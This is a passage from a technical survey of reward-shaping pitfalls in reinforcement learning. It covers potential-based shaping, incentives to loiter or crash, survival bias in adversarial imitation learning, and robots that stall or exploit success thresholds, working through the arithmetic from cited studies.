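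The straight-line potential was no better than the sparse reward in LavaCrossing. In SimpleCrossing with the small view it was worse, with an area of 0.82 against 0.94 for the sparse reward.

The shortest-path potential requires a full map, which the agent does not have. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test giving the agent that information in another way, so part of the benefit may come from the map rather than from shaping.

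The most puzzling result came from SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view. All ten sparse-reward agents learned the task. With the shortest-path potential, seven agents reached final success rates of 94% to 100%, but the other three got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

### How training fails when the theorem holds

None of these results contradicts the theorem. The early deaths follow from its requirement that Φ be zero in terminal states. Φ is negative before the agent reaches the goal, so stepping into lava raises it to zero at once. Halfway to the goal, where Φ is −0.5, that step gives a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal gives about +0.12 with the straight-line potential.

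Over the whole episode, dying earns no extra shaping reward. An agent that dies and an agent that reaches the goal both get a discounted shaping total of 1, but only the one that reaches the goal also gets the task reward. An agent that stayed alive at the halfway distance forever would get 0.005 per step, for a discounted total of 0.5, which is the same amount it would get immediately by dying there.

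An agent with accurate value estimates would value the two equally. But early in training, PPO's *critic*, the network that predicts future reward, does not yet predict the instalments. Death therefore turns out better than the critic predicted, and PPO makes it more likely. Once the agent has reached the goal often enough, the task reward corrects this.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential Φ by 0.118 in cells next to lava. This did not improve learning, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava. Because Φ is still zero in the lava, lowering it in the adjacent cells increases the reward for stepping in by the same 0.118. It also makes approaching the opening less attractive, since the opening is a gap in the line of lava.

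Another failure shows up when discounting is left out of the accounts. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part measures progress. When Φ is negative, the second part is a small positive reward on every step, including steps where the agent turns round or bumps into a wall, and it is larger farther from the goal. If the agent stays at its starting distance for 324 steps, this second part adds up to 3.24 without discounting, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps.

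In the three failed runs, episodes that timed out had an undiscounted total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal had 2.11 to 2.14. Discounting reverses the order, because a timed-out episode is then worth at most 1 and a 20-step success about 1.8. A plot of undiscounted reward per episode would therefore show looping agents outscoring successful ones.

PPO also usually evaluates an action by how far the rewards that follow exceed the critic's predictions, with less weight on later steps, rather than by adding up the whole episode's rewards. With this study's settings, the weight falls to about 29% after 20 steps and 5% after 50. The rewards that cancel an early shaping reward may come later than that, so the critic's predictions have to account for them.

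If the critic predicts exactly V − Φ, the shaping reward cancels when the return is compared with that prediction, so shaping has no effect on learning. In this idealised case, shaping can help or harm only before the critic has learned to predict V − Φ. Here the critic may never learn to do so exactly, because Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid and the critic's input covers only a small patch.

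Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the reward for delay had caused the loops. They added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the goal, which turned the small reward per step into a small penalty. Two of the ten agents still never learned, and the rest looped about as often as before.

But the shift also gave the final step into the goal a shaping reward of about −0.92, which nearly cancels the task reward of 0.94 for a 20-step success. The reward for delay therefore cannot explain the loops by itself, and their cause remains unknown. Possible causes include the critic's limited view and the training software's automatic rescaling of rewards, which changes the size of the shaping signal. Ten runs per condition are too few to show much about how common the problem is.

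### Why robotics often uses direct shaping

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, note that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics rewards the state directly. For example, a robot gets a reward at every time step for being upright, not just for becoming more upright.

They compared the two forms on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward covered speed and turning, with penalties for things like jerky movement and high torque. They then added terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned, symmetrical legs, either directly or as potentials. They trained each version ten times.

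The potential form was only slightly faster, but it was more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, against 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone. It was also much easier to tune, because its performance changed far less when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. A heavy direct reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, since a running robot needs to lean and sway.

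These results favour potentials, which Jeon and colleagues recommend where possible, but they also suggest some reasons for direct shaping. The most basic is that a designer may want to change the optimal policy. The robots with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while those with potentials ran at 0.639. Potentials are better if the target height is only meant to help the robot learn to run. But if the robot has to fit under something, height is part of the task, and a shaping term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged is unsuitable.

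The exact formula can also make learning unstable, as Jeon and colleagues found when they included γ in the shaping term. They set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the return. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 analysis offers a likely reason. When Φ is positive, multiplying Φ(s′) by γ makes the shaping reward negative for any improvement smaller than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ. At Φ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.008. A robot that makes 100 decisions per second will often improve by less than that in one step.

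Leaving out γ gives up the guarantee, though only by a little:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

At γ = 0.99, the simplified term equals exact potential-based shaping plus a direct reward of 1% of Φ at each step. This hardly matters for a running robot. In a task where reaching the goal ends the episode, staying in a high-scoring state forever would add Φ to the discounted return, so the designer should keep Φ well below the reward for success.

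Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found a more serious problem with long episodes outside robotics, in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. They studied Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rewards so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One existing method keeps this bonus from changing the optimal policy by subtracting the accumulated bonus at the end of the episode. Because later rewards are discounted by γ per step, the deduction must grow by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier needs a deduction about 23,000 times as large. In single test runs, agents trained this way never scored. A related method with a delay of one step did better, but still worse than the plain bonus.

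Forbes and colleagues instead adjust the bonus only when it would change which actions look best under the task reward. Their method is not potential-based, and its guarantee depends on good value estimates and a training algorithm that settles on stable policies. The best version of the method outscored the plain bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038), so a looser guarantee was more useful than a strict one in this game.

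### Potentials from vision-language models

Writing a good Φ takes knowledge of the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gets Φ from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model receives a short description of the goal and two images of the robot, and picks the image that is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from many such choices. The score is mapped to a value between 0 and 1, and the potential is 0.9 times that value, except in terminal states, where it is zero. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. As the score improves during training, the method recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored steps.

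Since a poor potential doesn't change the optimal policy, Müller and Kudenko could use small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters. The models were often wrong. On simulated robot-arm tasks, they picked the right image 75% of the time for opening a microwave and 59% for pressing a button, but did no better than chance for opening a drawer or a door. On the four tasks with the 16-billion-parameter model, it picked the image shown second at least 80% of the time.

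Even so, agents learned faster with the potentials than with the sparse reward in all five tasks where the labels were better than chance, and the potentials helped slightly in the other two. A rival method that adds the learned score directly to the task reward did about as well in two of those five tasks and interfered with learning in the other three. In the button-pressing task, agents with the learned potential also did better than those with a dense reward written by people. Each comparison used five runs per method.

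Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with labels computed from the true distances and deliberately made some wrong. In the door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting, agents eventually learned even when every label was wrong. They started more slowly than agents with only the sparse reward, as expected from a potential that points away from the goal, but later overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potential still made the agents explore more efficiently. Some of the benefit in the main experiments may therefore have come from extra exploration rather than from the model's estimates of progress.

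## Loitering: when staying near the goal pays more than finishing

Direct shaping can give a policy more reward for staying near the goal than for finishing, as with the gripper that hovered 4 cm from its target. The finishing bonus needed to prevent this depends on the reward per step and the discount factor.

### When waiting beats finishing

Suppose that reaching the goal ends the episode with a bonus B, and that waiting nearby gives r per step. Waiting forever is worth r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − γ). Waiting therefore beats finishing immediately when

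r / (1 − γ) > B.

With a reward of r = 0.9 per step and γ = 0.99, waiting near the goal gives a discounted return of 90 if there is no time limit, or about 57 if 100 steps remain. A bonus of 10 for finishing is less than either, and less than the return from waiting even with 12 steps left.

An agent that waits one step before finishing gains r but receives a bonus worth γB instead of B, so waiting increases its return if r is more than (1 − γ)B. For a bonus of 10 and γ = 0.99, that threshold is 0.1 per step. A shorter time limit doesn't change this, because waiting another step still increases the return as long as the agent can finish afterwards. An agent that can tell how much time is left therefore does best to wait and finish at the last moment, which is a form of edge-of-success behaviour.

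The table compares some alternatives at γ = 0.99, with no time limit.

| Reward | Wait nearby forever | Finish now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 per step nearby; the goal gives 10 and ends the episode | 90 | 10 |
| 0.9 per step nearby; the goal gives 100 and ends the episode | 90 | 100 |
| 0.9 per step nearby; the goal gives 1 per step and the episode continues | 90 | 100 |
| −0.1 per step nearby; the goal gives 10 and ends the episode | −10 | 10 |

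A larger bonus prevents loitering, but how large it must be depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, it would have to exceed 900. Letting the episode continue after the agent reaches the goal works at any discount factor, provided that each step at the goal gives more reward than each step near it. The problem therefore comes from combining a positive reward per step with an episode that ends at the goal.

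Adding a constant c to the reward on every step does not change how policies rank when all episodes have the same length, as in the soccer match. If the policy can end the episode, the constant adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. The size of this term grows with T, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

### When crashing beats finishing

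Making the per-step reward negative stops loitering, but it can make an early crash the best policy. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is 200 steps away and gives a bonus of 10, and the agent can crash in 5 steps. Reaching the goal or crashing ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, the return is about −85 for reaching the goal and −4.9 for crashing. Crashing would give a higher return than reaching any goal more than 14 steps away.

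A designer can add a penalty for crashing, but in this example it has to be more than about 84 before the trip to the goal is worth more than crashing. A penalty just above that may still be too small for the agent to learn to reach the goal. With a penalty of 90, crashing is worth about −91 and wandering forever without finding the goal is worth −100, so an agent that has not yet found the goal would still do better to crash. The penalty has to reach about 99 to remove that advantage, which is the same as giving the agent a reward of −1 per step forever after the crash.

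### Survival bias in imitation learning

The clearest published treatment of both failures comes from *adversarial imitation learning*, where the reward is learned instead of written by hand. A network called the *discriminator* learns to tell an expert's recorded actions from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward the more its actions look like the expert's.

Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, so they rank actions in the same order. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the reward after an episode ends is implicitly zero. The agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode under the first reward, whatever the expert did, and by ending it under the second. The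 first effect is now known as *survival bias*.

Their example has three states: 1, 2 and a goal. The agent can move from 1 to 2, from 2 back to 1, or from 2 to the goal. The expert goes straight from 1 to 2 to the goal. An agent that goes back once follows the path 1, 2, 1, 2, goal. Half of its moves are from 1 to 2, the same share as the expert's, so the best possible discriminator gives that move D = 1/2. Moves from 2 to the goal make up a quarter of the agent's moves and half of the expert's, so they get D = 2/3. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so that move gets D = 0.

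With the reward −log(1 − D) and base-10 logarithms, these three moves earn 0.301, 0.477 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path is worth

0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77,

while the path with the detour is worth

0.301 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.301 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06.

The expert's path would score highest only if the move from 1 to 2 earned less than about 2% of what the final move earns, but here it earns 63%. Even an agent that already copied the expert perfectly would gain by going back, because every move on the expert's path would then have D = 1/2 and earn the same amount. Perfect imitation is therefore not a stable outcome of this training.

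Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well an agent can do from the sign of the reward alone. They fixed the discriminator at D = 1/2 for every input, so the agent got the same positive reward on every step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, this agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A good score on a task like this may therefore owe more to the sign of the reward than to anything the agent learned from the expert.

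### Giving the end of the episode a reward

To correct this, they stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. When an episode ends, the agent enters an artificial *absorbing state*, which it never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. If that reward is rₐ per step, ending the episode is worth an additional γrₐ/(1 − γ). The third row of the table describes the same repair, but here the demonstrations determine the size of the reward.

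In the three-state example, a perfect imitator would now earn 0.301 on every step, before and after reaching the goal. Going back would replace one of these rewards with zero, so the detour would earn less in total.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching one of three blocks as quickly as possible and pushing one block next to another. People gave the demonstrations by controlling the gripper in virtual reality. With the positive reward and no correction, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly. However, the published listing of the method uses a different reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), so the comparison may have changed the reward as well as how episode endings were handled.

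That formula can give positive or negative rewards, but it does not remove the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. They therefore recommend learning a reward for the absorbing state when using this formula too.

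### Neutral rewards

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) argued in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that the same formula, whose reward can be positive or negative, is enough without the absorbing state. They called it a *neutral reward*.

Suppose an idealised discriminator gives R for every expert action and 0 for anything else, and the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing gives R. Alternating between a wrong action and the expert action that undoes it gives 0, γR, 0, γ³R and so on, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). That is at least R when γ is 0.618 or more, and about 50R when γ = 0.99. If wrong actions instead give −R, the same alternation returns −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better.

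The second result assumes that a wrong action sets the agent back by only one expert step. If it sets the agent back by two, the agent loses R once per cycle and gains R twice. At γ = 0.99, repeating that cycle forever is worth about 33R, so looping again gives a higher return than finishing. The argument also assumes that the discriminator recognises expert actions perfectly and rewards them from the start.

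Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grids. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode before the time limit. In the other three grids, mistakes such as stepping into lava or opening the wrong door also end it. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
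| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Absorbing-state method | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit. An agent trained with the constant negative reward solved the Empty task without any information about the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the penalties early.

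In GoToDoor, the agent has to open the red door, but opening any of the four doors ends the episode. The absorbing-state method scored 26%, about the same as choosing a door at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the single absorbing state, which has the same reward however the agent got there. If that reward is 0.3 per step, entering the state is worth about 30 at γ = 0.99, so the last action's own reward hardly matters. But they used their own version of the method with a different training algorithm, and it also learned more slowly, so the result may partly reflect the implementation.

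The neutral reward did much worse in a later study. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The table gives the results for the three main formulas, scaled so that the expert scores 1. A fall or similar failure ends the episode in the first four tasks, while episodes in the last two have a fixed length.

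| Task | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The formulas performed almost identically when the policy could not change the episode's length, as expected from the arithmetic for a constant. When the agent could fall, the positive reward performed far better. The neutral reward's failures fit the early termination that Kostrikov and colleagues had described.

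Wang presents the positive reward's success as conflicting with their results, but the tasks are different. In five of Wang's six tasks, episodes don't end on success, so a bias towards surviving could do no harm. The sixth, BipedalWalker, also ends when the robot reaches the far end of the terrain, but the positive reward still scored 0.97 there. Positive rewards did not always work. A formula that gave at least 1 per step, even for behaviour nothing like the expert's, scored 0.24 on Walker2d and failed on Ant. Wang suspects that this guaranteed reward damages learning early in training.

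Neither positive nor negative rewards are therefore safe for every task. A designer needs to know whether the policy can end the episode, and whether each possible ending is a success or a failure.

### Robots that stand still

In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained an inspection robot to find a position from which it could see a given target. During training, the robot often turned back and forth on the spot until the time limit. They attribute this to a reward for facing the target, which the robot could collect without going anywhere.

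Without discounting, the published reward values make standing still worth about 5 and finishing about 15. A stationary robot gains up to 0.2 per step for facing the target and loses 0.05 per step, so it can gain a net 0.15 per step. Over 100 steps that comes to about 15, minus 10 for running out of time. Success gives 10, plus about 5 for the progress made on a typical path of 2.1 metres.

A collision ends the episode with a penalty of 10, so with these values, moving beats standing still until the time limit only if the robot succeeds more than about 60% of the time. In tests that allowed no collisions, the trained policy succeeded in 81% of episodes, so standing still isn't the best policy. A policy that moved at random succeeded in only 6%. Standing still was probably a local optimum that the robot found before it could navigate.

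Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each step on which the robot had stayed within about 9 cm of its position for the previous three steps. Standing still until the time limit then scores about −43, which is worse than the −10 for an immediate collision, so the penalty could have encouraged crashing. The 81% success rate suggests that this did not become a serious problem.

An agent can also stall without any reward for doing so. In *RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model controls simulated robot arms by calling software tools. Some tools move the robot, while others only return information, such as whether the task is complete. The model was first trained to imitate a stronger model's successful demonstrations. After this stage, its most common failure was to check whether the task was complete, find that it wasn't, and then keep calling information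 tools until it reached its call limit.

The imitation stage produced this behaviour, but a reward for success alone might not have removed it. Li and colleagues used a method that compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If all eight fail and get zero, there is nothing to reinforce. They therefore used the reward

1 for success − 0.5 × min(e, 160) / 160,

where e counts the information requests between a failed check and the next robot action, after the first four in each such run. A failed attempt that keeps acting now scores higher than one that stalls. The penalty can't exceed half the reward for success, so every success still outscores every failure.

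A policy could avoid the penalty by giving up, or by issuing a robot command that only lets time pass. Either would score zero, so success remains the better option. After reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 31.2% to 44.0% on one set of tasks and from 57.8% to 73.3% on another. The share of pointlessly repeated calls on the first set fell from 10.4% to 2.8%. These changes reflect the whole training stage, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

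### Does rewarding progress reward stagnation?

In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), Tan, Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score a robot's progress on a task from camera images, with 0 at the start and 1 at completion. They argue that using the plain increase in this score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as the reward encourages the robot to stay in a good state instead of finishing.

Their derivation adds up the discounted rewards over N steps. The score of each intermediate state enters the sum twice. The agent gains it on arrival and loses it one step later, when the discount is stronger by a factor of γ. A fraction 1 − γ of the score is left over, so the return is

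−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + …] + γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N),

where the bracket covers every state between the first and the last. Tan and colleagues then let N grow without limit. The last term vanishes, and the return depends only on the discounted sum of the scores along the way. They conclude that the agent should reach a high score quickly and stay there.

If the episode ends at the goal, however, N is finite and the last term remains. Suppose the robot reaches a score of φ on its first step and stays there. Leaving out the constant −Φ(s₀), staying forever is worth φ. If the robot instead finishes on step N, where the score is 1, the return is

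φ(1 − γᴺ⁻¹) + γᴺ⁻¹ = φ + γᴺ⁻¹(1 − φ).

This is always more than φ, and is higher the sooner the robot finishes. From a score of 0.94, finishing earns another 0.06 and staying earns nothing. If the episode continues after the goal, the argument fails for a different reason, because the goal itself then has the highest score. The plain increase therefore doesn't make stagnation the best policy when the robot can reliably finish and the score is accurate.

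The incentive to finish can still be very weak. At γ = 0.98, the value used in the real-robot experiments, each step of delay reduces the value of the final 0.06 gain by only about 0.001. A risky last move may not be worth making. If a failed attempt would permanently lower the score from 0.94 to 0.3, the robot should try only if its chance of success is above 91%. A completion bonus of 1 would reduce that threshold to 38%.

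Tan and colleagues instead use the potential-based form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and add a completion bonus of 1 when the learned score reaches 0.95. Their proof that this shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged also assumes an episode that never ends. If the episode ends at the goal, the guarantee requires Φ to be zero there, but the published formula keeps it near 1. This roughly doubles the advantage of finishing over waiting, so in this case the departure from the theorem discourages loitering.

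On eight real-robot tasks, the full method averaged a 95.2% success rate, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. On ten simulated tasks, the difference was much smaller (81.0% versus 79.9%), but the full method needed fewer attempts.

In a separate test on three real tasks, removing the potential-based shaping cut the success rate from 85.0% to 41.3%. Tan and colleagues report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stopped there, which they say confirms their argument. But they do not say whether this version kept the completion bonus. Without the bonus, the weak incentive to finish could explain much of the drop. If this version rewarded the robot with Φ itself on every step, rather than the increase in Φ, the result would be ordinary loitering. Waiting at Φ = 0.94 would then be worth 47 at γ = 0.98, while finishing would be worth about 2,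 even with the bonus.

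## Edge-of-success behaviour: thresholds, brief contact and last-moment arrival

A success test such as "within 2 cm of the target" turns a continuous distance into a pass or a fail. A gripper 2.1 cm away fails and one 1.9 cm away passes, though for most purposes the two positions are equally good. Three patterns of behaviour can develop around such a threshold.

| Pattern | Reward behind it | Evidence |
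|---|---|---|
| Stopping just outside | Waiting nearby is worth more than finishing, or the reward barely changes at the threshold | Robots do stop just short, but in the clearest cases through imprecision. Staying out to keep collecting reward follows mainly from the arithmetic. |
| Touching the goal for an instant | Only the first contact counts | Documented in simulated robots |
| Arriving at the last moment | Only the end of the episode counts, and moving costs reward | Documented in a simulated walking robot |

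### Stopping just outside

A robot may stay outside the threshold because crossing it would end its ongoing reward, as with the gripper that hovers at 4 cm. Clear examples of this are hard to find. The closest is the robot that Tan and colleagues saw stopping in "good-enough" states, but the cause of that behaviour is uncertain.

The better-documented cases involve a reward that hardly changes at the threshold. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, recorded a three-fingered robot pushing a cube to a target position, or lifting it to a target position and orientation. For pushing, the reward per step at a distance of x metres was

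k(x) = 4 / (e³⁰ˣ + 2 + e⁻³⁰ˣ).

This gives 1 at the target, 0.92 at 1.9 cm and 0.91 at 2.1 cm, so crossing the 2 cm threshold adds less than 0.02 per step. Suppose one policy gets the cube to 2.5 cm within two seconds and leaves it there, while another leaves the cube 10 cm away for three more seconds and then brings it to 0.5 cm. Over the remaining 13 seconds, at 50 steps per second, the first policy collects about 567 and the second about 524, so the first has the higher return even though it never succeeds.

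Gürtler and colleagues saw something similar with lifting when they trained new policies on the recordings. On real-robot data of mixed quality, the algorithm IQL averaged a return of 827 and a success rate of 11%, while the algorithm CRR averaged 633 and 17%. The success rates varied too much between training runs to rank the two algorithms, but the IQL policies often brought the cube close to the target without meeting the tolerance. These policies lacked precision. They had no incentive to stay outside the tolerance, because the episodes didn't end at the goal and placing the cube more accurately would have earned more.

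Tighter tolerances make the problem worse. *PolicyIK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-jointed arm to bring its gripper within 1 mm and 0.2° of a target pose. The rewards for closeness change by at most 2% of their range over the last millimetre. The policy's inputs must also make such small errors detectable. The arm settled short of the goal until inputs scaled to the tolerance were added.

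When a success test has two conditions, a reward based on the sum of the errors can be higher for a failing pose than for a passing one. If each error is divided by its tolerance (here 1 mm and 0.2°), a pose off by 0.2 mm and 0.3° has a total error of 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 and fails on the angle. A pose off by 0.9 mm and 0.19° has a larger total, 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85, but passes. Liu and colleagues therefore base their precision rewards on the larger of the two scaled errors, which is at most 1 exactly when the pose passes.

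### How the definition of success changes the result

Suppose a reaching task has a tolerance of 2 cm, and ten successive readings put the fingertip at 12, 8, 4, 1, 3, 5, 3, 1.5, 2.3 and 1.6 cm from the target. The fingertip is within tolerance at the fourth, eighth and tenth readings, but drifts out again after the fourth and the eighth. Whether this counts as a success depends on how the test defines success.

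| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Within 2 cm at any time | Pass |
| Within 2 cm at the last reading | Pass |
| Average of the last three readings is at most 2 cm | Pass (1.8 cm) |
| Within 2 cm at each of the last three readings | Fail |
| Share of readings within 2 cm | 30% |

If the episode had stopped one reading earlier, the fingertip would have failed the test at the last reading too. If the episode had ended on first contact, it would have stopped at the fourth reading, and the log would have shown a quick, clean success with no record of the fingertip leaving.

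Gürtler and colleagues distinguish three of these measures. *Momentary success* means meeting the tolerance at a single time step, and they report the share of steps on which this happens. *Transient success* means meeting it at any time in the episode. *Success* means meeting it at the end of the episode, which they consider likely only if the robot has held the cube in place for a while. The table gives their figures for several sets of recorded attempts. The "expert" policies are the best ones they trained, and the last row is an equal mix of expert attempts and attempts by a weaker policy with noise added to its actions.

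| Recorded attempts | At some point | At the end | Share of time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, simulated, expert | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Pushing, real, expert | 98% | 92% | 78% |
| Lifting, simulated, expert | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| Lifting, real, expert | 87% | 67% | 52% |
| Pushing, simulated, half expert and half weak | 86% | 53% | 48% |

The last column is lower partly because the robot needs time to get the cube to the target. The difference between the first two columns is more informative. In a fifth of the real lifting attempts, the robot reached the target pose but had lost it by the end.

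The reward didn't encourage this, because the policy received it at every step near the target. Gürtler and colleagues point to dropped cubes, which they link to vibrating fingers and noisy position estimates. A gap between transient and final success therefore shows that the robot isn't holding the goal, but it doesn't show that the policy is exploiting the test.

The mixed recordings show how lenient the transient test can be. The expert half succeeded in 94% of attempts under either definition, so the weak half must have touched the goal in about 78% of attempts but finished there in only about 12%. A cube sliding around a small arena will often cross the target by accident.

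The rule for ending an episode matters as much as the test for success. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tasks for comparing policies across robots with different bodies, uses a different rule for each of its two tasks. In the reaching task, the episode always runs to a fixed time limit, and the robot gets a bonus of 1 for every step near the target. Parakh and colleagues explain that an arm often still has some speed when it arrives, so ending the episode at first contact would count a brief touch as success. In the pushing task, the robot has to push a block across a line, and the episode ends with a single bonus of 1 as soon as the block crosses.

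Neither rule gives the robot a reason to loiter. In the reaching task, arriving doesn't end the bonus, and in the pushing task, finishing early avoids further distance penalties. However, a hard shove satisfies the pushing rule as well as a controlled push does, which is fine if the block only has to cross the line but not if it has to stop somewhere.

### Rewarding only the last second

The fullest account of last-moment behaviour comes from work on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Designers usually train such robots to match a commanded speed, which makes a jump difficult, because the robot has to speed up before it and slow down after it. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, instead gave the robot a target 1 to 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The task reward was

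r_task = (1/Tᵣ) × 1/(1 + d²) if t > T − Tᵣ, and 0 otherwise,

where d is the distance to the target in metres, t is the time since the start, T is 6 seconds and Tᵣ is 1 second. The robot therefore earned nothing for its position in the first five seconds, and could take whatever route and gait it liked. The policy's inputs included the time left.

When the reward window was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the episode then ended and the robot started afresh, but a real robot would have crashed. A robot that passes straight through the target at 2 m/s, halfway through a 0.1-second window, collects 99.7% of the maximum task reward without stopping. With a one-second window, it collects about 79%, so it gains noticeably more by stopping.

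Throughout the episode, the robot also paid penalties for rough or wasteful movement:

r_penalties = −c₁‖q̈‖² − c₂‖τ‖² − c₃N − c₄‖a − a₋₁‖² − c₅ Σ‖ẍ_f‖².

Here q̈ denotes the joint accelerations, τ the joint torques, N the number of collisions, a − a₋₁ the change in action since the previous step, and ẍ_f the acceleration of each foot. The constants c₁ to c₅ are the weights. With a speed-matching reward, the robot often has to track the speed less closely to reduce these penalties, whereas with the final-position reward it can reduce them freely as long as it arrives in time.

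Because the task reward came so late, Rudin and colleagues added a temporary shaping reward for moving in the right direction:

r_bias = v · (x* − x) / (‖v‖ ‖x* − x‖).

In this formula, v is the robot's velocity, x its position and x* the target. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the robot's movement and the direction to the target, so moving slowly towards the target earns as much reward as running. This could have rewarded loitering, but the training code removed the term once the task reward reached half its maximum.

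Discounting then produced a second kind of last-moment behaviour. The robot receives the task reward in the last second no matter when it sets off, but the penalties are larger while it walks, and discounting gives later penalties less weight. The robot therefore learned to stand still and then run suddenly at the target.

Suppose the robot makes 50 decisions per second, γ is 0.99, and walking to the target takes two seconds. If the robot waits three seconds before setting off, the discounted penalty for the walk is 22% of what it would be if it left immediately. Discounting also favours running over walking. A one-second run takes half as many time steps as the walk, so without discounting its total penalty is smaller only if its penalty per time step is less than twice the walk's. With discounting, and both movements timed to finish at the five-second mark, that limit rises to about 2.65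 times.

Rudin and colleagues wanted the robot either to use all its time or to wait at the target. They could not simply set γ to 1, because they needed a lower value for stable training. They added a *stalling penalty* instead:

r_stall = −1 if ‖v‖ < 0.1 m/s and d > 0.5 m, and 0 otherwise.

This penalty also has thresholds. Under its formula, a robot can avoid the penalty by creeping along at 0.11 m/s or by pacing back and forth, though Rudin and colleagues do not report either behaviour.

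They compared their reward with two others, a speed-matching reward and a version of r_task that applied at every step. The table gives the hardest terrain that each policy crossed in at least 95% of attempts.

| Terrain | Speed matching | Position at every step | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |
| Stairs (step height) | 0.22 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
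| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps (height) | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.2 m |
| Obstacles (length) | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |

The speed-matching policy had an easier test. It passed if it covered four metres, even if it crashed afterwards, while the final-position policy had to finish within half a metre of the target without crashing. The comparison with the version rewarded at every step is less certain, because Rudin and colleagues did not tune that version further. Still, one would expect its weakness on obstacles, for the same reason that a distance reward can leave a gripper stuck behind a wall.

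The final-position reward made training less stable, and changing only the random seed could make a run fail. The critic had to predict a single late reward that the robot received only if it had not crashed first. Rudin and colleagues collected more experience per update and shortened the episodes from 20 seconds to 6. They also treated the time limit as a true end, which was correct because the task stopped then and the policy's input included the time left. The real robot jumped over a 0.6-metre gap and climbed onto a 0.55-metre box, both well short of the simulated limits.

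### Later versions of the end-of-episode reward

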